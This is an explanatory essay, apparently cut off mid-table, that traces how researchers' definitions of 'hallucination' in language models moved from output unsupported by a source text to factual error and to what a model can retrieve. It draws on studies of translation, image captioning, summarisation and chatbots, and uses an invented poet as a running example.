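# How the meaning of "hallucination" in language models changed: from factual error to unfaithfulness to what a model can know

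## What a model's output can be checked against

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" usually means a false statement that a system presents as fact, such as when a chatbot invents a court case or gives a real scientist the wrong birthplace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as inaccurate or misleading information that an AI system presents as factual. But the word has had other meanings, and researchers still dispute which one to use.

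In language research, "hallucination" first meant output that the system's source text did not support, whether or not the output was true. Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source text, people began to use the word for factual errors of almost every kind. Since about 2024, some researchers have tried to return to the earlier meaning of unfaithfulness to a source, but they now also count the model's training data or its retrievable knowledge as a source. Many others still use the word for factual errors.

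Each of these meanings involves checking a model's output against something, which we can call the reference. The dispute is largely about what the reference should be. Which references are available depends on how a language model works.

### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its input is a prompt, which may be a bare question or a question with many pages of documents attached. The program splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

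P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Nothing in this loop compares the growing sentence with the facts.

The program usually picks words partly by chance. Suppose a model gives Leeds a probability of 50%, Hull 30% and York 20% after the words "The poet was born in". If the program draws at those odds, it will produce Hull about three times in ten. A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the odds. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, Leeds rises to about 66% and Hull falls to about 24%. As T approaches zero, the probability of Leeds approaches 100%. Because the picks are usually random, the same model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next, which makes it harder to say what the model knows.

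The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. As Bengio and colleagues describe the process, developers first pre-train the model by exposing it to billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and rewards for outputs that people prefer or a program can verify. The training data are everything the model learned from in both stages.

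A model answers a question using its weights and the prompt, without access to its training data. Researchers call the information that training left in the weights "parametric knowledge."

### Where the training data end

Developers stop collecting training data before they release a model, so the model learns little or nothing about events after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation page for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026. Anthropic defines this as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, which allows for patchy knowledge near that date. The model can answer a question about an event in August 2026 correctly only by guessing well or with help from a document.

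Declared cutoff dates are a rough guide to how recent a model's knowledge is. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which scores dropped. Scores for xAI's Grok-4 dropped in late 2024, close to the company's declared cutoff of November 2024, although the model gave November 2023 when asked. The match was much worse for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores dropped in September 2023 although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024. When asked, that model gave September 2021. Scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, in early 2023 and late 2024, perhaps because separate phases of training used data of different ages.

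Part of the cause is the training data. *Dated Data* (2024) found that snapshots of the web contain much material older than the snapshot's date, and that developers' attempts to remove duplicate documents often leave old versions in. A model may therefore have learned mostly from an outdated version of a page, even though a newer version also dates from before the cutoff.

### Answering from memory and answering from a document

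*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) compares question answering to school exams. In an open-book test, the system may look up information in an outside source, while in a closed-book test it must answer from its weights alone. Many commercial products take the open-book approach by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the web or a company's files and gives the results to the model along with the question.

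A model can answer much more accurately when given a relevant text than from memory, even if it saw the answer in training. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured this difference with nanochat, a family of small models whose whole pre-training text is public. They searched the 97 million training documents for answers to 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, and used another language model to discard passages that contained the answer's words but didn't answer the question. They found answers to 66% of the questions. The largest nanochat models answered about 28% of those questions correctly from memory, and about 52% when given a 200-word extract from a training document that contained the answer.

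The larger models were also more than twice as accurate from memory when the answer appeared in more than fifty training documents as when it appeared in one to five. Questions about a minor figure whom the training data mention only once or twice are therefore hard to answer from memory.

Nanochat models are much smaller than commercial models, so the percentages do not apply to commercial ones. Some of the failures with the extract may also be due to the extract itself, since the researchers cut it mechanically around the matching words. On a second set of questions, the same models got 57% to 59% right with such extracts and 75% to 78% right with the passages the question writers had used. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be unable to produce a fact that is in its training data, and can get a question wrong even when the answer is in its prompt.

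Developers can also train a model for open-book use. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that their weights would store few facts. In one case, accuracy on a closed-book test fell from 40.3% to 3.8%. The useful check on such a model is whether its output follows the document it receives, since there would be little point in checking the output against the model's memory.

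### Four references

A person who wants to check an output can therefore hold it against four different things.

A model's output is easiest to check against the supplied text, meaning the article, search result or other document in the prompt. A reader can compare the two without judging whether the document is true.

When most people call an answer wrong, they mean that it doesn't match the world. Checking this requires an authority outside the model. For a birthplace, a civil register is normally enough. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens* that for other questions the choice of authority can be difficult and even controversial.

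Checking against the training data avoids that difficulty, because the data are a fixed body of text and the only question is what they contain. But they are enormous and may contain contradictions, and many developers keep them secret. Gu and colleagues could search nanochat's training data because its makers chose public data. For most commercial models, an outsider can only infer what the training data contained.

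The last thing an output can be checked against is what the model can retrieve from its weights. This is narrower than the training data, as the nanochat results show, and nobody can observe it directly. Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) accept that an outsider cannot tell a stored but unreachable fact from one that was never stored, so they count knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under at least one rewording of the question that adds no information.

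Faithfulness is agreement between an output and a named reference, whether or not that reference is true. Many authors use the word only for agreement with a supplied text, but the wider sense lets us ask what any output is faithful to. Factuality is agreement between an output and the world. An accurate summary of a mistaken article is faithful to the article but not factual.

### A poet from Leeds

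An invented case shows how the references can differ. A minor poet was born in Leeds. The model's training data include a biographical note that correctly gives Leeds, and the model can retrieve that fact. A user asks where the poet was born and attaches a magazine article that wrongly gives York. The model may answer Leeds, York or Hull, which appears in neither text.

In a variant, the only difference is that the biographical note wrongly gave Bradford, which is what the model can retrieve.

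| Biographical note | Model's answer | Supplied article (York) | World (Leeds) | Training data | Retrievable from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Leeds | conflicts | agrees | agrees | agrees |
| Leeds | York | agrees | conflicts | conflicts | conflicts |
| Leeds | Hull | conflicts | conflicts | conflicts | conflicts |
| Bradford | Leeds | conflicts | agrees | conflicts | conflicts |
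| Bradford | York | agrees | conflicts | conflicts | conflicts |
| Bradford | Bradford | conflicts | conflicts | agrees | agrees |
| Bradford | Hull | conflicts | conflicts | conflicts | conflicts |

Only Hull is wrong on every count. With the correct note, Leeds is true and faithful to the training data but unfaithful to the article, while York is faithful to the article but false and unfaithful to the training data. Whether York is a bad answer depends on what the user wanted. It is the right answer if the user asked for a summary of the article, but it misleads a user who wanted the poet's real birthplace and attached the article as a possible help. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) describe the same conflict in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In their example, a prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real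 address. They expect a researcher on summarisation to call this a hallucination and a researcher on general question answering to disagree.

Because the biographical note is wrong, checking an answer against the world and checking it against the training data can give different results. Bradford is false, but the model has reproduced what it learned, so the error comes from the note. Leeds is true, but nothing in the article, the training data or anything the model can retrieve supports it. That answer will satisfy someone who cares only about factuality, but someone who also wants answers to have support will consider it a lucky guess.

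If the article is removed from the prompt, the answer "Hull" is still false, but it no longer contradicts a supplied text. The answer "York" was a faithful report of a bad source when the article was in the prompt, but without the article it is a wrong answer of the same kind as "Hull". The wording is identical in both cases, so nobody can classify the answer by reading it alone.

Retrieval can also fail. Suppose the correct note appeared once among millions of documents, and no rewording of the question ever gets the model to answer Leeds. Hull still conflicts with the training data, but not with anything the model can retrieve. A similar problem arises if the article discusses the poet's work but never mentions a birthplace, because Leeds then goes beyond the article without contradicting it. Whether to treat an unsupported claim like a contradicted one is an old question in this field,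 and the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination developed in response to it.

### Declining to answer, and sounding sure

The model can also reply "I don't know", which is called abstention. This reply makes no claim about the birthplace, so it conflicts with none of the four references. It can still be a poor answer, most clearly when the user asks what birthplace the article gives and the article is in the prompt.

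Models differ a good deal in how often they abstain. Pęzik and colleagues told every model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Grok-4 declined 6.5% of the questions about events before its measured cutoff and 77% of those about later events. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%, so it still tried to answer about two thirds of the questions about events after its cutoff.

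A model can also hedge, which falls between a flat answer and abstention, as in "I'm not sure, but perhaps Hull." Kim and colleagues group hedged answers with abstentions as expressed uncertainty, and they call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Other researchers use "confidence" for a number, such as the probability that the model assigns to its answer. In the example of the weighted draw, the model gave Hull a probability of 30%. If chance selects Hull, the user may read only "The poet was born in Hull," which is worded confidently despite a low probability that the user never sees.

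## Output unsupported by its source: images, translation and summaries, 1986 to 2022

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" first named something that engineers wanted a machine to do. In his doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) set out to build a network that would clean up fingerprint images. Examiners match prints by the points where ridges branch or end, and sweat pores and other noise create many false ones. Mjolsness planned to begin with a network that turned random input into clean patterns resembling fingerprints, a stage he called hallucination. Because the input was random, the output had no source to be faithful to. He would then modify the network so that a noisy print would produce a similar print without the noise.

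Researchers in computer vision later used the word for adding detail to photographs. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, enlarged pictures of faces from as few as 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128. For each point in the new picture, their program found the training photograph that looked most like the input around that point and used its fine detail as a guide. Eyebrows and lips appeared even where the input held little evidence of them. Baker and Kanade wrote that the additional pixels were "in effect, hallucinated."

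The method depended on faces being alike. On 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, it did worse than ordinary interpolation, which fills in new pixels by blending neighbouring ones. Baker and Kanade pointed out that enlarging a picture adds no information, but expected people to be much more confident about recognising a face in the larger version. So even when used approvingly, "hallucination" meant convincing detail that went beyond the evidence.

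*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) credits Baker and Kanade with the first use of the term. But Mjolsness submitted his thesis in September 1985, before the first version of Baker and Kanade's paper (1999).

### From a technique to a fault

An early use of the word for generated text came in 2015, when Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, published samples from small networks that wrote one character at a time. One network had learned from 96 megabytes of Wikipedia and produced pages with headings, lists and links. Karpathy noted with amusement that a web address in one sample did not exist and that the model had "just hallucinated it." He used the same word for pages of nonsense algebraic geometry. The network had no source text to follow, so the only way to find the error was to check whether the address existed. In that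 respect, his use is closer to today's complaints about chatbots than to most of the research that followed.

That research mostly concerned systems with a definite input. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) cites a 2017 paper by Sam Wiseman, Stuart Shieber and Alexander Rush as an early report of "hallucinating". They worked on programs that write basketball reports from tables of game statistics. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the table lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses, but the report gives their record as 18–4. It also adds that Houston has won six of its last seven games, which the table doesn't cover.

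By 2018 the word was common enough for the computer scientist Ehud Reiter to write a blog post about it, *Hallucination in Neural NLG* (2018). NLG, or natural language generation, means producing text by computer. Reiter thought it completely unacceptable for a system to invent content when it communicates medical, financial or engineering information. He added that he wouldn't be happy to visit a restaurant because a system had invented a low price range for it.

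Reiter also explained why the usual tests missed the fault. Developers scored their systems with measures such as BLEU, which counts how many words and short sequences of words in the output also appear in a text that a person wrote for the same input. These measures penalize a wrong price no more than a harmless synonym, because each counts as one mismatched word. Researchers who wanted to count hallucinations needed a different test, and the first was developed for translation.

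### Translations that come loose

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used "hallucination" for translations "completely untethered from the source material." Later papers cite this work under the name of another author, Katherine Lee. The team looked for sentences that a system translated tolerably well until the source changed slightly.

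The test that Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted from it runs as follows:

1. Translate the source sentence and compare the result with a human translation, using a version of BLEU that runs from 0 to 1. Continue only if the score is above 0.09, which sets aside sentences that the system could not translate in the first place.
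2. Put one extra word at the beginning of the source sentence and translate it again.
3. Compare the new translation with the system's own first translation. If the score is below 0.01, count a hallucination.

A score below 0.01 means that the two translations have almost nothing in common, though their sources differ by one word. In the original 2018 experiments, at least one inserted word produced such a score for 73% of the sentences when the system always took the most probable next word. The share was 48% when the system kept several partial translations as it worked and chose the best complete one. Training on altered sentences made these failures significantly less frequent.

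The test is automatic, so nobody has to judge what the sentence means. But it looks only for large changes in the output, so it misses sentences whose translations are unrelated to the source even before the extra token is added. Its results also depend on the cut-offs. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used scores of 20 and 3 on the 100-point version of BLEU, and inserted the extra token at the start of the translation instead of the source. Hallucination rates from such tests are comparable only if the researchers chose the same settings.

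Raunak and colleagues asked why some sentences are so fragile. They suspected that the system had memorised them. To measure this, they trained ten small translation models, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a German–English collection of 160,000. For every pair they could then compare models that had seen it with models that had not:

memorisation = average score of models trained with the pair − average score of models trained without it

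A high value means the models translated the sentence well only if it was in their training data. The researchers took the 100 pairs with the highest values and 100 random pairs from the rest, and tried 30 common words at the front of each source sentence. Fifty-one of the memorised sentences produced at least one hallucination, compared with one of the random sentences.

The size of the gap depended on the translation score used to measure memorisation. It was 51 to 1 with a score based on runs of characters, 42 to 2 with BLEU, and 8 to 4 with a crude score that accepted only exact matches, so the direction was the same each time. A plausible explanation is that the model had linked a whole German sentence to a whole English one, and the extra word broke the link.

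### What an unrelated translation looks like

Some hallucinations occur without any tampering with the source. Raunak and colleagues call these natural hallucinations and divide them into two types. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source. One of their models turned a German sentence about the need for rigorous controls into a declaration that "blood alone moves the wheel of history." An oscillatory hallucination repeats itself, as when a sentence about a factory reaching 30 million pizzas became a string of phrases about what the US has been.

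To find a cause, they added about 21,000 mismatched pairs, in which the English sentence did not translate the German one, making up about 12% of the training data. They varied which side of each pair repeated, then gave each model the same German sentence about an unpleasant situation that the speaker wants to avoid in future.

| German sentences in the added pairs | English sentences in the added pairs | Sample output |
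|---|---|---|
| none added | none added | a correct translation |
| all different | all different | a remark that the US is not alone |
| 21, each repeated 1,000 times | 21, each repeated 1,000 times | a short sentence about what "she said" |
| 21, each repeated 1,000 times | all different | a looping sentence about the US and the past |
| all different | 21, each repeated 1,000 times | a footballer's comment on a victory |

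The samples fit their conclusion that particular kinds of bad data produce particular kinds of hallucination. When one German sentence is paired with a thousand different English sentences, no single continuation is right, and the model falls into a loop. When many German sentences are paired with the same English sentence, the model can learn to produce that sentence for unrelated sources. The models were small and the researchers created the noise for the purpose, so the experiment shows that such data can cause hallucinations, but not how often it does so in commercial systems. The researchers note that programs that automatically collect translations from the web could plausibly create all four patterns.

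Other researchers looked inside translation systems for signs of hallucination. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* estimated how much each source word contributed to the output and found that the source contributed little when the model hallucinated. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* found that in hallucinated translations, the source's influence came from a small subset of its words and hardly changed as the translation went on. The distribution of influence across the source words was a better sign of hallucination than the source's overall influence. If this is right, a hallucinating system may still be responding to its source, but only to a fixed part of it.

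All this work uses the word only for severe faults. Raunak and colleagues place hallucinations at the extreme end of translation faults, and they exclude overly short translations and copies of the source, which the 2018 team had included. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) likewise reserves the word for content detached from the source and warns that hallucination in translation is unlike hallucination in summaries or question answering. By this standard, a translation with one wrong name is only a mistranslation, although one wrong word is enough to count as hallucination in a caption or summary.

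### Objects missing from the picture

Anna Rohrbach, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues applied the word to captions in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). The source here is a photograph, and a hallucination is an object that the caption mentions but the photograph doesn't contain. Their metric, CHAIR (caption hallucination assessment with image relevance), has two forms:

CHAIR-i = number of hallucinated objects ÷ number of all objects mentioned

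CHAIR-s = number of captions with a hallucinated object ÷ number of all captions

Suppose one caption reads "A man at a table with a laptop and a cup", but the photograph has no cup. A second caption reads "A dog on a couch", and its photograph shows both. One of the six objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIR-i is 1/6, or about 17%. One of the two captions contains a hallucination, so CHAIR-s is 50%.

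A program could do the count because the photographs came from a public collection in which people had already labelled 80 kinds of object. It matched the caption's words, including synonyms such as "puppy" for "dog", against those labels and against captions people had written for the same photograph. The metric is easy to compute and repeatable, but it ignores everything outside the 80 kinds. A caption that gives the man the wrong coat, or puts the laptop under the table, can still get a perfect score.

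With standard training, the systems they tested named an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. Higher scores on the usual measures did not guarantee fewer hallucinations, which supports Reiter's complaint. One system received further training to raise its score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. The score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

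The team also compared the errors with the guesses of a program that saw only the preceding words of the caption. The systems that hallucinated most tended to make the same errors as this program would, such as adding a cup to a table because written English often mentions cups on tables. Baker and Kanade's program did something similar on purpose when it supplied eyebrows. Mentioning a cup would still count as an error if there were one just outside the frame, since the caption is supposed to describe the picture.

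### Summaries that misreport and summaries that add

A caption that says more than its photograph shows is nearly always bad, but summaries are harder to judge because people often add details that the article leaves out, such as a first name or a date. Joshua Maynez, Shashi Narayan and colleagues studied this in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). A system writes an abstractive summary in new words instead of copying sentences. As Liu and colleagues restate the paper's definition, a summary contains a hallucination if the document doesn't support some part of it, even if that part is true.

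They divided hallucinations into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, and an extrinsic hallucination adds information that a reader can't infer from it. In one of their examples, the article reports that Goldsmith, a member of parliament, has won his party's vote to stand for mayor of London, and that his main rival will probably be Sadiq Khan. One system's summary called Khan a former mayor of London, which is an intrinsic hallucination because it combines pieces of the article into a claim the article doesn't make. The summary that came with the article contained an extrinsic hallucination, the election year 2016, which is correct but doesn't appear in the text the systems received.

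The article never denies that Khan was once mayor, so in the original scheme an intrinsic hallucination need not contradict the document. Ji and colleagues later defined intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source, and extrinsic ones as those that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their definitions are now the usual ones.

To illustrate the distinction with the invented poet from Leeds, suppose an article says only that the poet's second book came out in 1962 and doesn't mention a birthplace.

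| Summary | Article | World | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poet's second book came out in 1962. | supports it | true | faithful |
| The poet's second book came out in 1972. | contradicts it | false | intrinsic |
| The Leeds-born poet's second book came out in 1962. | silent on Leeds | true | extrinsic |
| The Hull-born poet's second book came out in 1962. | silent on Hull | false | extrinsic |

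The last two summaries get the same label, although one of them is true. Finding out which one requires checking sources other than the article, which Maynez and colleagues did as a separate step.

"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" (2020) tested four systems on 500 BBC news articles from the XSum collection. Each system summarised each article in one sentence. Three people compared every summary, including XSum's own, with its article and marked the words the article did not support. They labelled these words intrinsic if they misrepresented information in the article, or extrinsic if they added information that was not in it. In a second task, annotators judged whether the summaries containing hallucinations were still true, and could consult other sources to decide.

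| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | no figure |

About three quarters of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, usually an extrinsic one, and so did about three quarters of the journalists'. The makers of XSum had used the opening sentence of each article as its summary and the rest as the document. Journalists put essential facts in the opening sentence and don't always repeat them, so the "summary" often contains facts that the remaining text lacks. Systems trained on thousands of such pairs learn to include facts from outside the document, but unlike journalists, they have no reliable way to get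 them. Ji and colleagues name this mismatch between source and target text as the main way training data cause hallucination.

Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the systems' additions to the source (extrinsic hallucinations) were erroneous. The best system, BertS2S, started from a network already trained on a large amount of general text. Of its summaries, 26.9% were faithful and 34.7% were faithful or true, so 7.8% were hallucinated and true, about a ninth of its hallucinated summaries. For the other three systems, between 3% and 7% of hallucinated summaries were true.

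The study also tested whether a program could replace the annotators. Scores based on shared words had a rank correlation of less than 0.2 with human judgements of faithfulness, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order and 0 would be none. A program that estimated whether the summary followed logically from the article reached 0.43, still far too low to replace human readers.

### Hallucinated but true

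Treating every unsupported addition as a fault does little harm when nine in ten are false, but the case for doing so weakens as systems improve. Meng Cao, Yue Dong and Jackie Cheung argued in *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2022) that much of the unsupported content in newer summaries was factually correct and could help readers by giving them background. They used the same BBC collection and a later system, BART, which had been trained on a large body of general text before it was trained on news summaries.

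These results are more favourable than those from 2020, probably only partly because the system was better. Cao and colleagues judged names, dates and other entities individually, while Maynez and colleagues judged the truth of the whole summary, so a summary with one true addition and one false one counted as false.

Cao and colleagues also proposed a way to separate the true additions from the false ones automatically. For each entity in a summary, the method hides the entity and asks for two probabilities:

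prior = P(entity | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(entity | rest of the summary, article)

For "Leeds" in the third summary of the poet's book, the prior is the probability that a language model gives to "Leeds" when it sees only "The ___-born poet's second book came out in 1962". The posterior comes from a second model that also reads the article. It tends to be low for false additions and higher for true ones, because the article's other details point towards the true ones and the model learned facts about the world in training. A simple classifier then uses both probabilities to label each entity, based on the most similar labelled examples. Cao and colleagues reported that the classifier did much better than two existing methods, and used its labels as a reward to train a summariser that made fewer false additions.

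The method treats high probability under language models as evidence that a claim is true, without using an encyclopedia. This works for well-known facts, but it would probably fail for obscure ones, and a common misconception could pass as a fact.

Whether a true addition is welcome depends on the task. Ji and colleagues report that tolerance for hallucination is very low in summarisation and in turning data into text, where users need the output to stick to the source, and higher in open-ended conversation, where a system should also be engaging. They accept that a true addition can make a text more informative, but note that most of the literature treats all extrinsic hallucinations with caution because a reader who has only the source can't check them.

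### One definition for all tasks

By 2022 each branch of research used the word "hallucination" in its own way, and Ji and colleagues surveyed these uses together. They defined hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content," and described this as the most inclusive and standard definition. They treated faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and followed Maynez and colleagues in keeping factuality separate. The survey also mentions work that does not separate faithfulness from factuality and takes the source as the standard of fact, which makes a faithful summary factual by definition.

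Researchers had shown that a language model can be induced to reveal personal details from its training data, such as a real person's email address. Ji and colleagues count this as hallucination because the address was not in the input, although the output is true and copied exactly from what the model learned. Most people would call it a leak, and it would not be a hallucination under a definition based on the training data.

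The "source" also varies by task. It is an article in summarisation, a table in data-to-text work, and the earlier conversation or a set of supplied facts in dialogue. In question answering, according to the survey, research on hallucination was at an early stage and had no standard definition, but researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source. That changes what the definition means, even though its wording stays the same, because an answer unfaithful to world knowledge is a false answer.

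A single paper can also confuse unsupported claims with false ones. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) repeat the survey's definition of an extrinsic hallucination, but then describe such hallucinations as introducing "unnecessary, incorrect details." In their example, the English translation of a Spanish sentence about a boy jumping over a creek adds that the creek is large. The source doesn't support "large", but nothing in the Spanish makes it incorrect. Berberette and colleagues would rather replace the word "hallucination" with terms from psychology. Bang and colleagues kept the word, but in 2025 they redefined extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data.

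In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), Kees van Deemter, a researcher in language generation, examined how researchers had classified hallucinations and omissions in data-to-text systems. He found the classifications unclear and proposed combining them on the basis of logic, by checking whether the text follows from the data and whether the data follow from the text. For example, the data might record a temperature of 12 degrees and 4 millimetres of rain on Monday. "It rained on Monday" follows from the data, but the data don't follow from it, so it omits something. "Monday was dry" contradicts the data. "Monday was wet and windy" is consistent with the data but doesn't follow from them, so it adds something. It also omits the temperature, and a single label for the whole sentence would hide the fact that it does both.

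Logical definitions make the categories sharper but leave open what a reader may assume. "It was freezing" follows from a reading of −3 degrees only for someone who knows where water freezes. Without such general knowledge, almost any natural paraphrase risks counting as unsupported. But if readers may use it, a date that any informed reader could supply may count as supported, and the annotators' "2016" becomes hard to classify. Van Deemter himself concluded that all current thinking about hallucination still had limitations, and discussed what this implied for large language models. The difficulty is plain when the input is only a question, such as "Where was the poet born?", because any answer that names a birthplace, whether Leeds or Hull, goes beyond that input.

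## Chatbots and the spread of the factual-error meaning, 2021 to 2024

A chatbot often answers questions without a source text. Under a strict reading of the older definition, even a correct answer about someone's birthplace would then be an extrinsic hallucination. Most researchers avoided this by treating the world as the source, as work on question answering already did. Liu and colleagues report that many later papers broadened the definition in the same way, and that many current ones use "hallucination" simply to mean fluent text that is factually wrong.

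Companies dropped the source from the definition. When Facebook, now Meta, released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned that such systems hallucinate, which it explained as making "confident statements that are not true". In November 2022 Meta published Galactica, a model for scientific writing, with a warning that language models are prone to hallucinate text, and withdrew it two days later. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and news outlets soon began calling its mistakes hallucinations.

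An early test shows how poorly the source-based definition fitted these systems. The data scientist Teresa Kubacka made up a physical phenomenon, the "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", and asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT gave a plausible explanation with plausible references, and Kubacka had to check whether the phenomenon might exist after all. The answer was wrong because it described something that does not exist. It could not have misreported a source text, because the prompt did not contain one.

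### Closed and open domains

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document that accompanied the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources." This is close to the definition that Ji and colleagues had called standard a year earlier, but it has "untruthful" in place of "unfaithful" and "certain sources" in place of "the provided source content".

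OpenAI then distinguished two kinds of hallucination. In a closed-domain hallucination, the user tells the model to use only a given text, and the model adds something that the text doesn't contain. In an open-domain hallucination, the model confidently gives false information about the world without reference to any particular text.

A true statement can be a closed-domain hallucination but not an open-domain one. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize an article about a poet using only the article, which never mentions the poet's birthplace. A summary that begins "The Leeds-born poet" contains a closed-domain hallucination, even though the poet was born in Leeds. If another user asks only where the poet was born, "Leeds" is correct. "Hull" is a hallucination in both cases, in the first because the article doesn't support it and in the second because it is false.

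OpenAI also measured the two kinds separately. It used both human judges and GPT-4 itself to judge closed-domain hallucinations. For open-domain ones, it collected real outputs that someone had flagged as not factual, reviewed them and worked out the correct facts where it could. GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. Because the open-domain test began with errors that people had already noticed, it is probably a weaker measure of errors that escape notice.

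Errors on subjects the user doesn't know may matter most. OpenAI warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who get correct answers on familiar subjects learn to trust the model on unfamiliar ones.

The closed-domain sense did not reach the general public. In 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary named "hallucinate" its word of the year and added a sense in which an artificial intelligence produces false information. Dictionary.com chose the same word and defined it as producing false information and presenting it as if it were true. Neither definition mentions a source text, so neither covers a true statement that a model wrongly adds to a summary.

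### Two taxonomies from 2023

Researchers still needed to describe unfaithful summaries as well as false answers. Two surveys from the autumn of 2023 tried to cover both with the word "hallucination", and later papers often use their categories.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, divided hallucinations by what the output conflicts with:

- Input-conflicting hallucinations depart from what the user supplied, either the instruction or the material to work on. In one example, a user asks for a summary of a paragraph about a friend called Hill, and the model calls him Lucas.
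- Context-conflicting hallucinations contradict something the model wrote earlier. A reply about the commissioner of America's National Basketball Association starts with Adam Silver and later calls him Stern, the name of his predecessor.
- Fact-conflicting hallucinations contradict established knowledge of the world. Asked for the mother of Afonso II of Portugal, the model names Queen Urraca of Castile instead of Dulce of Barcelona.

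The "conflicting" categories also include unsupported claims, so the name is slightly misleading. In the 2025 journal version of the survey, Zhang and colleagues describe giving a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asking which Japanese temple his mentor had returned to. The paragraphs didn't name the temple, but the model named one anyway, which Zhang and colleagues count as input-conflicting. They also count every unverifiable claim as fact-conflicting. They acknowledge that others disagree, since an idea for a research paper can't be checked against existing knowledge either, but they wanted a rule that people could apply.

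Their definition excludes vague, incomplete and biased answers, as well as replies of "I don't know" to questions the model should be able to answer. They treat these as separate problems.

Most of the survey by Zhang and colleagues concerns fact-conflicting hallucinations, as did most research at the time. They suggest two reasons for this focus. Earlier work had already studied the other kinds of hallucination, whereas factual errors posed a new difficulty because there was no single authoritative source to check them against. Factual errors also did more harm in practical use.

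Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used two main categories. A factuality hallucination is a discrepancy between the output and the real world. It may contradict a known fact, as when a model says that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, or it may be a fabrication that nobody can verify, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user provided or from the rest of the output, and comes in three forms:

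- Instruction inconsistency: the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers the question.
- Context inconsistency: the user supplies a text that says the Nile rises in the Great Lakes region, and the summary says it rises in mountain ranges.
- Logical inconsistency: the model solves 2x + 3 = 11, correctly reaches 2x = 8, and then concludes that x = 3.

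Huang and colleagues explained that people now used language models as general assistants, and that the models' hallucinations mostly appeared as factual errors. This change affected even how the paper defined the older terms. Its introduction defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that a reader can't verify from the source, but a few pages later the definition becomes output that a reader can't verify from the source or from external knowledge bases. The true addition "Leeds-born" is extrinsic only under the first definition, because a reference work would confirm it.

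### The two taxonomies applied to one reply

Suppose a magazine article says that a poet was born in York and published a second book in 1962. The date is right but the birthplace is wrong. A user asks a model to summarize the article, and it replies: "The poet was born in Leeds. The York-born poet's second book came out in 1962 and won a national prize." The article doesn't mention a prize, and nobody can find a record of one.

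| Claim in the reply | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
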